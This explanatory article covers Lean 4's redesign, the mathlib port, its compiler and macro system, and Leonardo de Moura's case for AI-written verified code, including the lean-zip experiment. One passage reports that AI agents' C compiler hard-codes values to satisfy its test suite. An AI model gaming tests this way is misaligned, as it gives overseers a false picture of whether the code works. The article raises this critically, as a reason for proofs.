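# Lean 4 as a theorem prover and programming language: the redesign by Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich

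## What is Lean 4, and why did its authors rebuild Lean?

Lean 4 is a proof assistant and a general-purpose functional programming language. A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs that the computer checks step by step. The Lean project began in 2013. Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich started work on Lean 4, a complete reimplementation of Lean 3, in 2018. They released it in early 2021 and described it that year at the Conference on Automated Deduction (CADE). Mathematicians use Lean to check research proofs and to build mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics. Companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft use it to verify software.

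### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant needs every step of a proof, including those a textbook leaves to a trained reader, so it needs a language in which each step has an exact form. Lean uses dependent type theory. In most programming languages, a type classifies data. For example, 5 is a natural number and `true` is a Boolean. In dependent type theory, a type can also refer to particular values, so it can express a mathematical claim. A proof of the claim is a term of that type, just as 5 is a term of the type of natural numbers. Checking the proof means checking that the term has the stated type.

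A very small example comes from de Moura and Ullrich, in *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language*, their CADE paper:

```lean
def or (a b : Bool) :=
  match a with
  | true => true
  | false => b

theorem or_true (b : Bool) : or true b = true :=
  rfl
```

The first four lines are an ordinary program. The function `or` returns `true` if its first argument is true, and otherwise returns the second. The theorem states that `or true b` equals `true` for every Boolean `b`. The statement comes before `:=`, and the proof after it is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves anything of the form *a = a*. It works here because terms in type theory can be evaluated. With `true` as its first argument, `or` returns `true` whatever `b` is, so both sides of the equation reduce to the same value. The same proof would fail for the equally obvious `or b b = b`, because the computation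 cannot proceed until `b` has a value. The user has to split that proof into the cases `true` and `false`, and `rfl` proves each of them.

Even in this proof, the user leaves out both arguments of `rfl`, a type and a value of that type. The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what the user writes into fully explicit terms, infers that they must be `Bool` and `or true b`. For longer proofs, most people write `by` and a series of tactics instead of a term. Each tactic is a procedure that builds part of the proof. For instance, `simp` simplifies a goal with every lemma marked as a rewriting rule.

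The finished term then goes to the kernel, a small program that checks it against the rules of the type theory. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but the kernel should reject any incorrect term it produces. The system's correctness therefore depends on the kernel, and anyone who doubts the kernel can export a proof and run a separately written checker on it. Because the kernel checks the result, strangers can add automation to Lean without anyone having to trust them. De Moura (2024), in *Lean 4*, advised users to "Hack without fear."

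### From Z3 to mathlib

Before starting Lean, de Moura worked on automated reasoning at SRI International and then at Microsoft Research. He created Z3, an SMT solver, which automatically decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Microsoft used Z3 to find thousands of software defects, but it worked less well for verifying whole programs, because a minor edit to the code could break a proof that had previously succeeded. In 2013 de Moura and Soonho Kong started Lean at Microsoft Research. De Moura (2022) recalled in *Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* that they originally wanted a library for automating proofs inside other systems, including Dafny, Coq and Isabelle. Ullrich, in *Lean*, a 2024 talk on the project's history, calls this idea white-box automation, in contrast to a stand-alone solver, which is a black box.

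Lean 2, the first official release, followed in 2015 and looked much more like a conventional proof assistant. Around the same time, Ullrich came to Carnegie Mellon University as a visiting master's student from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and worked with Jeremy Avigad. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, he was the only person besides de Moura who added code to Lean for the next several years. His doctoral thesis, defended in 2023, documents Lean 4. De Moura now works at AWS. In July 2023 the two founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, with de Moura as chief architect and Ullrich as head of engineering.

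Lean 3, released in January 2017, let users write tactics in Lean itself, and within months some users had started mathlib. Mathematicians adopted Lean 3 faster than they had any earlier proof assistant. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized perfectoid spaces, a concept from current research. In late 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a proof he still had "small lingering doubts" about. Commelin's team had verified the crucial lemma by May 2021 and finished checking the full proof in July 2022.

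Carneiro, one of mathlib's founders, wrote in *Porting Mathlib* (2021) that the library had started with two goals, verified programming and formalized mathematics, but that mathematics had received far more attention. He attributed this partly to Buzzard's success in recruiting mathematicians and partly to the fact that Lean 3 ran programs so slowly that verified, optimized data structures were hardly worth writing.

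### The faults of Lean 3

De Moura and Ullrich credit Lean 3's success mainly to users' freedom to extend it, and most of their complaints concern the limits on that freedom. Many core parts of Lean 3 were written in C++, and users could not change them without editing Lean's source. Users could barely extend the parser and could not supply their own elaboration strategies.

Lean 3 ran metaprograms (programs that produce or change Lean code, proofs or syntax) slowly because it interpreted them on a virtual machine. Proof automation written this way was too slow to compete with the same automation in C++ or OCaml. This mattered because about 5% of mathlib consisted of metaprograms.

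Lean's notation system was also weak, with only simple substitution rules and a few ad hoc mechanisms. These couldn't express many useful abstractions, so libraries filled up with repetition. The tactic language suffered from accidental name capture, in which a name inside a tactic matches one of the user's names and Lean resolves it to the wrong one.

The last fault on the CADE paper's list, slow typeclass search, grew worse as mathlib grew. Lean uses typeclass search to infer, for example, that the integers form a ring. When several routes through the hierarchy of algebraic structures led to the same place, as they constantly do in algebra, the search could take exponential time. `simp` also scaled poorly, because Lean 3 kept rebuilding its set of rules and indexed them badly. In a synthetic benchmark by de Moura and Ullrich, a run with about 3,000 lemmas took 26.9 seconds in Lean 3 and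 1.15 seconds in Lean 4. With 500 lemmas the times were 0.89 and 0.18 seconds, so the gap widened with the number of lemmas.

By de Moura's account, the project grew step by step into a new programming language. The elaborator needed refactoring, and if the developers were going to rewrite the front end anyway, they should do it in Lean. For that they first needed a capable Lean compiler. The general-purpose language was thus at first a way to write Lean in Lean, so that users could access the parts that had been closed to them in C++.

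### The rebuild

The timeline on the Lean FRO's *About* page puts the start of work on Lean 4 in April 2018. In *Lean 4*, the talk that presented the new system, De Moura and Ullrich (2021) said that in 2018 they removed features they did not need and wrote a new runtime, a new compiler and a prototype parser in Lean. The parser's speed depended heavily on the compiler. At first the parser took 56 seconds to process one core library file. Two weeks later, after they had added an optimization that specializes code, it took 5 seconds, and in early 2019 a redesigned version on the new compiler took 20 milliseconds.

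The elaborator and the tactic framework followed in 2020. That October they deleted the old C++ front end, and by the end of the year Lean 4 could compile itself. The first milestone release, in effect a preview for feedback, came out in January 2021. De Moura expected the official release by the end of summer 2022, but it came out in September 2023. By 2024 Lean 4 contained more than 120,000 lines of Lean, though the kernel stayed in C++.

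While developing Lean 4, de Moura and Ullrich did not promise compatibility with Lean 3. The mathlib community knew this, and its paper, *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), told readers to expect a new, incompatible version of Lean. This decision is easier to understand because mathlib had only about 45,000 lines when work on Lean 4 began. It had 450,000 by January 2021 and nearly a million by July 2022.

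### Moving a million lines

Some differences between Lean 3 and Lean 4 were trivial, such as Lean 4's use of `by` and indentation where Lean 3 encloses a tactic proof between `begin` and `end`. But a Lean 3 file failed in Lean 4 even after someone had corrected its syntax, because the new elaborator was stronger in some places and weaker in others, typeclass search behaved differently, and many tactics did not exist yet. The two kernels were closely related, which gave the porters a starting point.

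Carneiro went through the options in July 2021. Teaching Lean 4 to read Lean 3 files looked attractive but was hopeless, because Lean 3 executes each command as soon as it has parsed it and can run arbitrary code in the middle of parsing. Porting purely by hand would be slow, and mathlib was receiving ten proposed changes a day. The answer was Mathport, a translation tool mostly by Carneiro and Daniel Selsam, with two components:

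- *Binport* took the fully elaborated terms out of Lean 3's compiled files and had the Lean 4 kernel check them. By July 2021 it had carried over all of mathlib. The output contained no source code, however, and it had lost the tactics, the notation and the hints that make a library usable.
- *Synport* produced source code. It had Lean 3 itself print the syntax tree of each file, which got round the parsing problem, and translated the tree into Lean 4 as best it could.

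Binport alone would have allowed a library that mixed old Lean 3 files with new Lean 4 ones. De Moura and Ullrich had suggested something like this at the launch. The Lean community's *Update on mathport (Dec 2021)* (2021) explains that the community mostly rejected the idea because it looked fragile, Lean 3 files could never import Lean 4 ones, and people wanted to use the new language in full.

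So the quality of synport's output became the main concern. For each definition or theorem, the tool looked for a counterpart in the new library, mathlib4. If the two were equal by computation, as in the `rfl` example above, it used the existing one. Otherwise it made a copy and marked the name with a ×. Maintainers could also record by hand which old name matched which new one. A full run took about three and a half hours and 32 GB of memory, and according to the blog in December 2021, it was hard to find even one output file that compiled cleanly.

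Mathport did not translate tactics, since metaprogramming differed too much between Lean 3 and Lean 4. People rewrote Mathlib's more than 40,000 lines of metaprogramming code by hand. In a thread that Bocanegra (2021) opened in April 2021, Commelin hoped for a "porting fest" that summer, but work on the theory files began a year and a half later.

In *mathlib4 porting status*, Kim Morrison (2022) announced the start of the port on November 11, 2022. Nobody could port a file before the files it imports, so a script listed every file whose imports were all done, starting with those that the most other files depended on. A wiki page tracked who was working on what, and color-coded graphs showed how far a given file was from being ported. Morrison roughly estimated three days per file along the longest chain of imports, which put a basic file on the topology of the real numbers about eight months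 away. Commelin then found a chain of 162 files, which would take about sixteen months at the same rate. Contributors immediately began looking for unnecessary imports to remove.

Maintaining two libraries at once turned out to be the hard part of the port. Mathlib's maintainers had decided not to freeze the Lean 3 version until late in the process, so people kept changing files that had already been ported, and someone had to port each change as well. In March 2023, Morrison (2023) complained that it took 20 minutes to decipher the state of one such file, with 86 others on the list. In April the maintainers began to limit these changes. By June 22 more than 90% of the library had been ported, and Kudryashov (2023), in *Freeze of mathlib3*, announced a July 14 cutoff for contributions to the Lean 3 version. On July 22 the maintainers tagged both repositories as "port-complete".

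*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main porting effort took ten months and covered about a million lines, or roughly a dozen files a day. That implies between three and four thousand files, which fits with the 4,000 that mathlib had reached by January 2024. It is less clear how many people took part. About 400 people had contributed to the Lean 3 library before the port, according to a reply to Levinson (2024), but that is not the number who worked on the port.

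Porting quickly meant putting off other work. Where a faithful translation failed, porters left a note describing the workaround and moved on. mathlib4 began with well over 5,000 of these notes, and about 1,500 remained in mid-2025. Reorganization of the library had to wait until the port was over. Outside the port, *Formalizing Norm Extensions and Applications to Number Theory* (June 2023) stayed on Lean 3 because most of the mathematics it needed had not yet been ported. The community's monthly news posts also stopped when the port began and resumed only in May 2024.

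In return the library became much faster to work with. Ullrich, in *Scaling Lean to the next Millions of Lines of Proofs*, compared mathlib before and after on a 32-thread desktop processor:

| | Lean 3 | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full build | 48 min | 21 min |
| Build time on a single core | 23 h | 5 h |
| Typeclass search within the build | 3 h | 1 h 46 min |
| Importing mathlib | 10.6 s | 1.5 s |
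| Disk space | 436 MB | 3.1 GB |

Disk use grew sevenfold because Lean 4 maps its compiled files straight into memory, which also makes imports quick. Typeclass search improved least and still took the largest share of build time. Mathlib took in as many changes in 18 months after the port as in the three years before it, by Michael Rothgang's count in a reply to Yin (2024). Riccardo Brasca cautioned in the same thread that many of these changes were maintenance, and doubted that the mathematics itself was growing faster.

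Carneiro ended his 2021 talk with the hope that nobody would have to do this again for Lean 5. The work might be different now. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents moved a verified C compiler from Rocq, another proof assistant, to Lean in six weeks.

### Lean in late 2026

Mathlib had about two million lines in 2025. By June 2026, according to the Lean FRO, it held more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. The FRO also counted over 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extension and 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean. AI systems now produce some of the largest proofs that Lean checks, including the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026.

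## How can one language be extended by its users, run fast and carry proofs?

The main example in the CADE paper is a program that simplifies Boolean expressions, together with a proof that it never changes their value. De Moura and Ullrich start by defining what an expression is:

```lean
inductive BoolExpr where
  | var : String → BoolExpr
  | val : Bool → BoolExpr
  | or : BoolExpr → BoolExpr → BoolExpr
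  | not : BoolExpr → BoolExpr
```

So an expression is a named variable, a constant, an "or" of two expressions or a "not" of one. The simplifier, slightly shortened here, works from the bottom up:

```lean
def simplify : BoolExpr → BoolExpr
  | .or p q => mkOr (simplify p) (simplify q)
  | .not p => mkNot (simplify p)
  | e => e
```

The helper `mkOr` returns `true` if either side is the constant `true`, and drops a side that is the constant `false`. `mkNot` flips a constant. In all other cases, the helpers build an ordinary "or" or "not". Given "x or not true", `simplify` turns "not true" into `false`, drops the `false` and returns `x`.

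To prove the simplifier correct, the user first has to say what an expression means. A second function, `denote`, takes a list of values for the variables (the context) and computes whether the expression is true or false. The theorem then says that an expression and its simplified version have the same value:

```lean
theorem denote_simplify (ctx : Context) (e : BoolExpr) :
    denote ctx (simplify e) = denote ctx e := by
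  induction e with
  | or a b iha ihb => simp [iha, ihb]
  | not a iha => simp [iha]
  | _ => rfl
```

The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. `simplify` returns variables and constants unchanged, so `rfl` is enough for them. For an "or", the user may assume that the theorem holds for both sides (`iha` and `ihb`). By an earlier lemma, `mkOr` gives the same value as a plain "or", and `simp` combines these facts. The case for "not" is similar. The proof covers every expression and all values of its variables, while a test suite can only try some expressions.

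The theorem is about the same `simplify` that the user ran, but the compiler and the kernel use different versions of it. According to *Recursive Definitions* in The Lean Language Reference, the elaborator first produces a version in which `simplify` still calls itself, and the compiler generates code from that version. Lean must then justify the recursion so that the kernel can accept the definition.

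### Recursion and its exceptions

The justification is necessary because unrestricted recursion would make the logic inconsistent. A proof of any statement P could call itself, which amounts to arguing that P is true because P is true.

Lean accepts `simplify` easily because the function calls itself only on parts of the expression it received. Lean recognizes this pattern automatically and translates the function into a form that always terminates. Other functions need a quantity that decreases with every call. In a loop over an array, for instance, the distance to the end of the array decreases as the index increases. Lean often finds such a quantity by itself, but its success can depend on small details of the code. The manual has a countdown function that Lean rejects when it tests `n == 0`, a Boolean comparison, and accepts when it tests the proposition `n = 0`.

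Many programs don't need any of this, because nobody intends to prove anything about them. Users can mark such a function `partial`. The compiler then runs it as written, while the kernel treats it as a constant of the right type whose definition it cannot unfold. Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, asked about an extreme case:

```lean
partial def part (x : Nat) : Nat := part x
def safe (x : Nat) := part x
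```

Lean accepts both definitions even though `part` loops forever, and it requires no mark on `safe`. The kernel can use only the fact that `part x` is some natural number. Lean requires the return type to have at least one value, as the natural numbers do, so nobody can prove a false statement this way. The developers could have made every caller of a partial function partial too, but Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, explained in 2024 that they chose not to. Users can therefore still prove things about the callers.

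Users can also replace the code that runs. With the attribute `implemented_by`, the compiler substitutes another Lean function for the original, and with `extern` it calls a C function. Lean's own library depends on this. In the logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, which is convenient for induction but impractical for arithmetic on large numbers. Arrays are defined in the logic as wrapped lists. Addition and some array operations therefore have a Lean definition for proofs and a C function for execution, as Böving pointed out in 2023.

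Nothing forces the two to agree. If the replacement is wrong, ordinary proofs remain valid, but the program may behave differently from the function they describe. (Proofs that rely on running compiled code are another matter, and a later section discusses them.)

Until recently, Lean could compute with floating-point numbers but prove almost nothing about the results, because the type had no logical content. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a logical model for them, released in August. Compiled code still uses the native operations, but users can now prove with `rfl` that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. The developers compared the model with the native implementation on cases from a standard test suite, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the two match.

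### From notation to macros

Mathematicians would rather write `ctx ⊢ p` than `denote ctx p`. In Lean 4 this takes one line, and Lean expands that line in stages:

```lean
infix:50 " ⊢ " => denote

notation:50 ctx " ⊢ " p:50 => denote ctx p

macro:50 ctx:term " ⊢ " p:term:50 : term =>
  `(denote $ctx $p)

syntax:50 term " ⊢ " term:50 : term
macro_rules
  | `($ctx ⊢ $p) => `(denote $ctx $p)
```

The user writes only the `infix` line, where 50 sets how tightly the symbol binds. Lean expands that line into the `notation` line, then into the `macro`, and finally into the last two commands. `syntax` adds a rule to the parser, and `macro_rules` defines how to transform what the parser has read. The backquote tells Lean to build a piece of syntax instead of evaluating it, and a dollar sign marks a hole to fill in.

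For most people, `infix` or `notation` is enough. Someone who needs more can write a macro whose right-hand side may be any Lean program that computes syntax. The CADE paper uses this to build a small language for Boolean expressions. A user can then write `a ↦ false, b ↦ true ⊢ b ∨ a`. Lean turns the part before `⊢` into a context and the part after it into a `BoolExpr`, then evaluates the whole to `true`.

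Separating the parser rule from the transformation also helps the editor. Lean 3 expanded notation while parsing, so tools such as go-to-definition had to be built into the parser. Lean 4 builds a complete syntax tree before it expands anything.

Macros have a well-known trap, which Ullrich and de Moura (2020), in *Beyond Notations*, illustrate with a notation for constant functions:

```lean
def x := 1
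notation "const" e => fun x => e
def y := const x
```

`fun x => e` is the function that takes an argument `x` and returns `e`. The user expects `y` to return 1 for every argument, because the only `x` they can see is the one on the first line. But plain substitution gives `fun x => x`, which returns its argument, because the `x` inside the notation captures the user's `x`.

Lean 4 avoids this by marking names. Each time it expands a macro, it attaches a fresh number, called a macro scope, to every name that the macro introduces. It does not change names that the user supplied. The result is `fun x.1 => x`, in which the two names differ, so the second `x` refers to the definition on the first line and `y` always returns 1. If a macro mentions a global definition, Lean also records which definition the name refers to, so a local variable with the same name at the place of use cannot be used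 instead.

Since macros can define other macros, a name keeps all of its numbers. Ullrich and de Moura give an example in which two definitions become `f.2` and `f.1.2`. If Lean had stored only the latest number, the two names would have collided.

The idea comes from the Scheme family of languages, but it matters more in a proof assistant because tactics have the same problem. One Lean 3 tactic script referred to the standard facts `propext` and `Iff.intro`. It broke when someone used it from a homotopy type theory library that had its own definitions with those names. In Lean 4, users can write tactics as macros, which get the same protection.

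A macro can put its pieces into almost any context, so Lean can't always detect a misspelled name in it until somebody uses the macro. Ullrich and de Moura added an optional early check for the common cases, and `notation` uses it by default.

### Changing Lean from inside

Macros cannot implement some notation because they rewrite syntax without access to types. For example, `⟨a, b⟩` can stand for a pair or any other structure with two fields, depending on the type Lean expects at that point. Users can handle such cases by adding an elaborator for the new syntax, which can look up the expected type and postpone its work if Lean has not yet determined that type. The built-in `⟨a, b⟩` works this way.

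*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists the parser, macro system, elaborator, tactic framework, proof automation, compiler and build system among the parts of Lean written in Lean. A user who imports the `Lean` package gets access to their data structures and can add a tactic, a command or a check for common mistakes without changing Lean's source.

A recent bug shows why Lean can safely be so open to extension. In August 2025 Lean gained `grind`, a large automatic tactic modeled on SMT solvers. For some time `grind` treated certain ways of writing the same bit-vector as different values and built invalid proofs from that. For example, 17 and 1 are the same four-bit number, because only the last four binary digits count, but `grind` treated them as different. The kernel rejected the invalid proofs, so users got an error message instead of a false theorem, and the 4.33.0 release fixed the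 tactic.

### Finding instances without repeating work

When a user writes `a + b`, Lean must find out what `+` means for the types of `a` and `b`. It looks for an instance, a declared rule such as "natural numbers have addition" or "if a type has addition, so do vectors over it". Because instances can depend on other instances, Lean needs typeclass search, which was slow in Lean 3.

Selsam, Ullrich and de Moura (2020), in *Tabled Typeclass Resolution*, test this with a tower of diamonds. Without some details, it has five rules, with B, L, R and T for bottom, left, right and top:

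```text
B n  gives  L n
B n  gives  R n
L n  gives  T n
R n  gives  T n
T n  gives  B (n+1)
```

Suppose that Lean needs T 20. No rule gives B 0, so the search must fail, but a naive search takes a long time to do so. It tries L 20, which needs B 20, which needs T 19, and so on down to B 0. When that fails, it tries R 20, which also needs B 20, so it repeats the whole search below B 20. The work doubles at each level, so the search reaches B 0 about two million times (2²¹), although the whole tower contains only 84 different goals.

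Lean 4 keeps a table of goals and the solutions found for each, and reuses those solutions when a goal comes up again. If a goal is in the table but has no solution yet, Lean suspends that branch and resumes it when a solution appears. This also handles cycles. Mathematicians may want rules that convert finite sets to finite multisets and back, but in Lean 3 such a pair could send the search into an endless loop. Caching one answer per goal would not be enough, because a goal can have several solutions and a later step may work with only one of them.

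Mathlib contained such towers. In a small part of its hierarchy, Selsam and colleagues counted five routes from commutative additive groups to the `+` operation, and almost four hundred from the top of the graph. Some harmless-looking searches went through the same tower more than 25,000 times and took over ten seconds.

In their experiments, they confirmed the exponential gain only on artificial problems, because they could not translate realistic mathlib searches into Lean 4 or the other systems. The gain for mathlib as a whole was much smaller, as the build times in the previous section show. The current manual still describes the same method.

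### From Lean to C

The compiler first discards everything that doesn't affect the result, including proofs such as `denote_simplify`, which only the kernel needs. It then translates the rest into a simple intermediate language, adds instructions for managing memory and emits C code, which a C compiler turns into machine code. An interpreter can also run the intermediate code directly, so users can try a new tactic as soon as they have written it. When the interpreter reaches a function that is already compiled, such as any in the standard library, it calls the compiled version.

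Memory is the difficult part for a language like Lean because its functions are pure, meaning they never change existing data. `simplify`, for example, returns a new expression and leaves the old one unchanged. This makes it easy to reason about but seems to require constant copying. OCaml and Haskell do the copying and use a garbage collector that periodically looks for data the program no longer uses. Lean instead stores with each object a count of the references to it. When the count is one and the running function holds that reference, no other part of the program is affected by a change, so the program can overwrite the object.

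Ullrich and de Moura (2020), in *Counting Immutable Beans*, show what the compiler does with `map`, which applies a function `f` to each element of a list. In slightly more readable form, the intermediate code is:

```text
map f xs = case xs of
  empty → return xs
  cell  → x = head of xs;  inc x
          s = tail of xs;  inc s
          w = reset xs
          y = f x
          ys = map f s
          return (reuse w for the cell y, ys)
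```

Here `inc` adds one to a reference count. `reset` checks whether the cell is shared. If it isn't, `reset` releases the cell's contents and keeps the empty cell for `reuse` to fill. If it is, `reset` drops this function's reference to the cell, and `reuse` allocates a new one.

When `map` adds one to each element of the list 1, 2, 3 and nothing else refers to the list, all three cells start with a count of one. `map` reads the first cell, and the `inc` raises the second cell's count to two, because the first cell and `s` both point to it. Then `reset` empties the first cell, which brings the second cell's count back to one. The recursive call therefore also receives an unshared cell, as does the next one. As the calls return, `map` fills the three old cells with 4, 3 and 2, so it allocates no new cells.

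Suppose another part of the program still uses the original list. The first cell then has a count of two, so `reset` leaves it intact. Both that cell and `s` now point to the second cell, so the second cell is shared too, and the same then happens to the third. `map` allocates three new cells (32 bytes each on a 64-bit machine), and the original list is unchanged. If only the last two cells had been shared, `map` would have reused one cell and allocated two.

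The same holds for `simplify`, which takes expressions apart and builds similar ones, and for arrays. Writing to an unshared array changes it in place, so Lean programmers can use hash tables in pure code, and much proof automation needs them. Reference counting has a bad reputation partly because it can't free circular data structures, but pure Lean code can't create these. Updating the counts also takes time, so the compiler leaves out many updates for arguments that a function only inspects, and uses slower thread-safe updates only for data that several threads may access.

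The weak point is that speed depends on whether data is shared, which the source code doesn't show. If a programmer overlooks one extra reference to a large array, Lean copies the array at the next write. The result is still correct, and the type checker reports no error.

### How fast is it?

Ullrich and de Moura first presented their measurements in 2019. They wrote small programs that do work similar to that of compilers and proof assistants, translated them into other languages and averaged 50 runs on a desktop computer. The table gives running times relative to Lean, so higher numbers mean slower programs. GHC is the main Haskell compiler, and MLton is an optimizing compiler for Standard ML. The times in the last two rows are relative to Lean's time for the plain tree updates.

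| | Lean 4 | GHC 8.8.3 | OCaml 4.10 | MLton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating expressions | 1.00 | 2.23 | 1.51 | 0.98 |
| Simplifying constants | 1.00 | 2.73 | 5.11 | 1.15 |
| Quicksort | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.37 | 0.54 |
| Updating a search tree | 1.00 | 2.44 | 1.03 | 3.25 |
| Same, saving every tenth tree | 1.49 | 3.88 | 1.91 | 3.48 |
| Same, saving every tree | 4.72 | 14.66 | 9.20 | 4.43 |

Lean was faster than GHC and OCaml in every row, though OCaml was almost as fast on the tree updates. The test saves trees to make the work harder for Lean, because saved trees are shared. Lean slowed down almost fivefold when the program saved every tree, but GHC and OCaml slowed down even more. When the developers switched off memory reuse, the plain tree updates took 3.2 times as long, so this optimization explains part of the result.

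These were preliminary results on programs the developers chose themselves, and symbolic work of this kind suits Lean's memory management. MLton was nearly twice as fast at sorting. Ullrich and de Moura suspected that this was because MLton stores plain machine integers in arrays, which Lean did not do in that test.

In June 2025 the Lean FRO switched to a new compiler after several years of work, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.22.0* (2025) records its release that August. Zwarich (2025), in *New compiler has been enabled*, reported that mathlib took about as long to build as before. Lean's own code had little to gain because it had long avoided the constructions that the old compiler handled badly. Newer code, such as the build tool Lake, improved more. Zwarich expected the main benefits to come from later optimizations that the old compiler would not have allowed.

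Rust is harder to match for speed than OCaml, since its programmers control memory directly. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat in December 2025, Oliver Butterley, who verifies cryptographic code written in Rust, was sure that Rust was faster, slightly in some cases and massively for highly optimized code. Another participant warned that people learn little from comparing languages unless they test the exact program they want to run. Proofs can save a Lean program some time, because a program that contains a proof that an index lies within an array can skip the check that Rust would make at run time. Nobody in the discussion knew how much difference this makes to a whole program.

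In the roadmap for its fourth year, the Lean FRO calls the code generator capable but says it still needs essential improvements. These include better performance, objects stored on the stack instead of the heap, and uniqueness annotations, which concern the sharing that programmers now have to track themselves.

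## Why does de Moura want programs and proofs in one language, and does AI-written code bear this out?

In February 2026 de Moura published two essays on what AI means for Lean and for software, *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* and *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. He begins the second with the problem that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and that people stop reading the code closely once it is usually good. Reviewers miss many bugs even when code is written at human speed. For two years they missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed users' private data.

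De Moura doesn't think more tests will solve this, because an AI can fit its code to whatever the tests check. He points to a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks. It can compile real programs such as SQLite, but by his account it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. A proof covers every input, so hard-coding values for particular tests wouldn't work. Few projects could spare the time for proofs when verifying a program normally took ten times as long as writing it, but AI has made them much less work.

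This argument does not depend on Lean. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) had already argued that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He added that if a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

De Moura goes further and wants the program and its proof in one language. His most direct reason is that nobody then has to translate the program. The theorem about `simplify` in the previous section is about the same function that the user runs. If the program were in Rust and the proof in Lean, someone would have to translate the program into Lean, and if they made a mistake, the proof would be about a different program.

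He also thinks an AI gets better guidance from Lean than from an SMT solver. A solver takes the whole problem and returns a pass or a fail. Lean shows the remaining goals and the available facts after every tactic, so an AI can see where its proof went wrong. Solver-based proofs also break easily, as he learned with Z3. In *Creator of Lean*, a 2026 interview on The Peterman Pod, de Moura describes a colleague at Amazon whose proofs could fail when she swapped two parts of a formula. He still wants powerful automation, because a tactic like `grind` can replace dozens of routine steps with one, but he thinks the AI should be able to run it step by step when it gets stuck.

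Since tactics are Lean programs, an AI can write new ones in the file it is working on. De Moura says that when he asks an AI to track down a bug in Lean, it writes metaprograms to test its guesses.

One language also makes some specifications easier to write. People often struggle to state in logic what a program should do, but they can usually write a slow version that is obviously right. An AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result.

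Not all of these reasons require a single language. Rocq (formerly Coq) also shows users the remaining goals, even when the program they are verifying is in C. Avoiding translation requires a single language, so it is the reason most directly tested in practice.

### lean-zip

De Moura's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. zlib is a C library that compresses data in countless programs. Morrison asked Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to rebuild it in Lean and prove that decompression always recovers the original data. Morrison began with what de Moura calls "a very complicated prompt", gave little guidance after that, and had the result in about a week. The work had four steps:

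1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm inside it.
2. It checked that this version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. It stated the key properties as theorems and proved them.
4. It started on a faster version, with a proof that this version is equivalent to the readable one.

De Moura's second essay gives the main theorem as it stood in February. With shorter names, it is:

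```lean
theorem zlib_round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

If the program compresses data at any compression level and then decompresses the result, the decompression succeeds (`.ok`) and returns the original data. The condition `small` restricts this to data of less than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gigabyte. The limit came from the proof. Claude had used "fuel", a counter that goes down with every step so that a function must stop, and picked a bound high enough to finish the proof. In the version that the Lean FRO showed in June 2026, the caller sets a maximum output size instead, and the theorem holds for all data up to that size. Programs that open untrusted files need such a maximum anyway, since a tiny file can expand until it fills the memory.

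The theorem looks like full correctness, but much simpler functions satisfy it too:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data :=
  rfl
```

These functions return the data unchanged and compress nothing. The theorem would also hold if Claude had misread the format in the same way in both the compressor and the decompressor, and then no other program could open the files. zlib's test suite is good evidence against both possibilities, but de Moura wants to replace that kind of evidence. Claude also proved the round trip for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip files. Kiran Gopinathan writes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that the proofs extend to the Huffman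 codes and the CRC32 checksum that these formats use.

The faster version was still in progress at the time of the interview. De Moura said Morrison was asking the AI to optimize the code without breaking any proofs.

### Trying to break lean-zip

In April 2026 Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or deliberately broken inputs to see whether it fails. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

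It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The developers of the C library zlib fixed at least two buffer overflows in 2026, according to the change log on zlib's home page. The verification company Theorem reported one of them, in which a function could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

Lean itself explains much of lean-zip's clean fuzzing result, because ordinary Lean code needs either a proof or a run-time check for every array access. The round-trip theorem can't explain the result, because it applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself, and fuzzers mostly supply broken files.

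Claude did find two bugs outside the verified code. One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader takes a compressed file's size from the archive's header and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The standard `unzip` tool first checks the listed size against the actual file.

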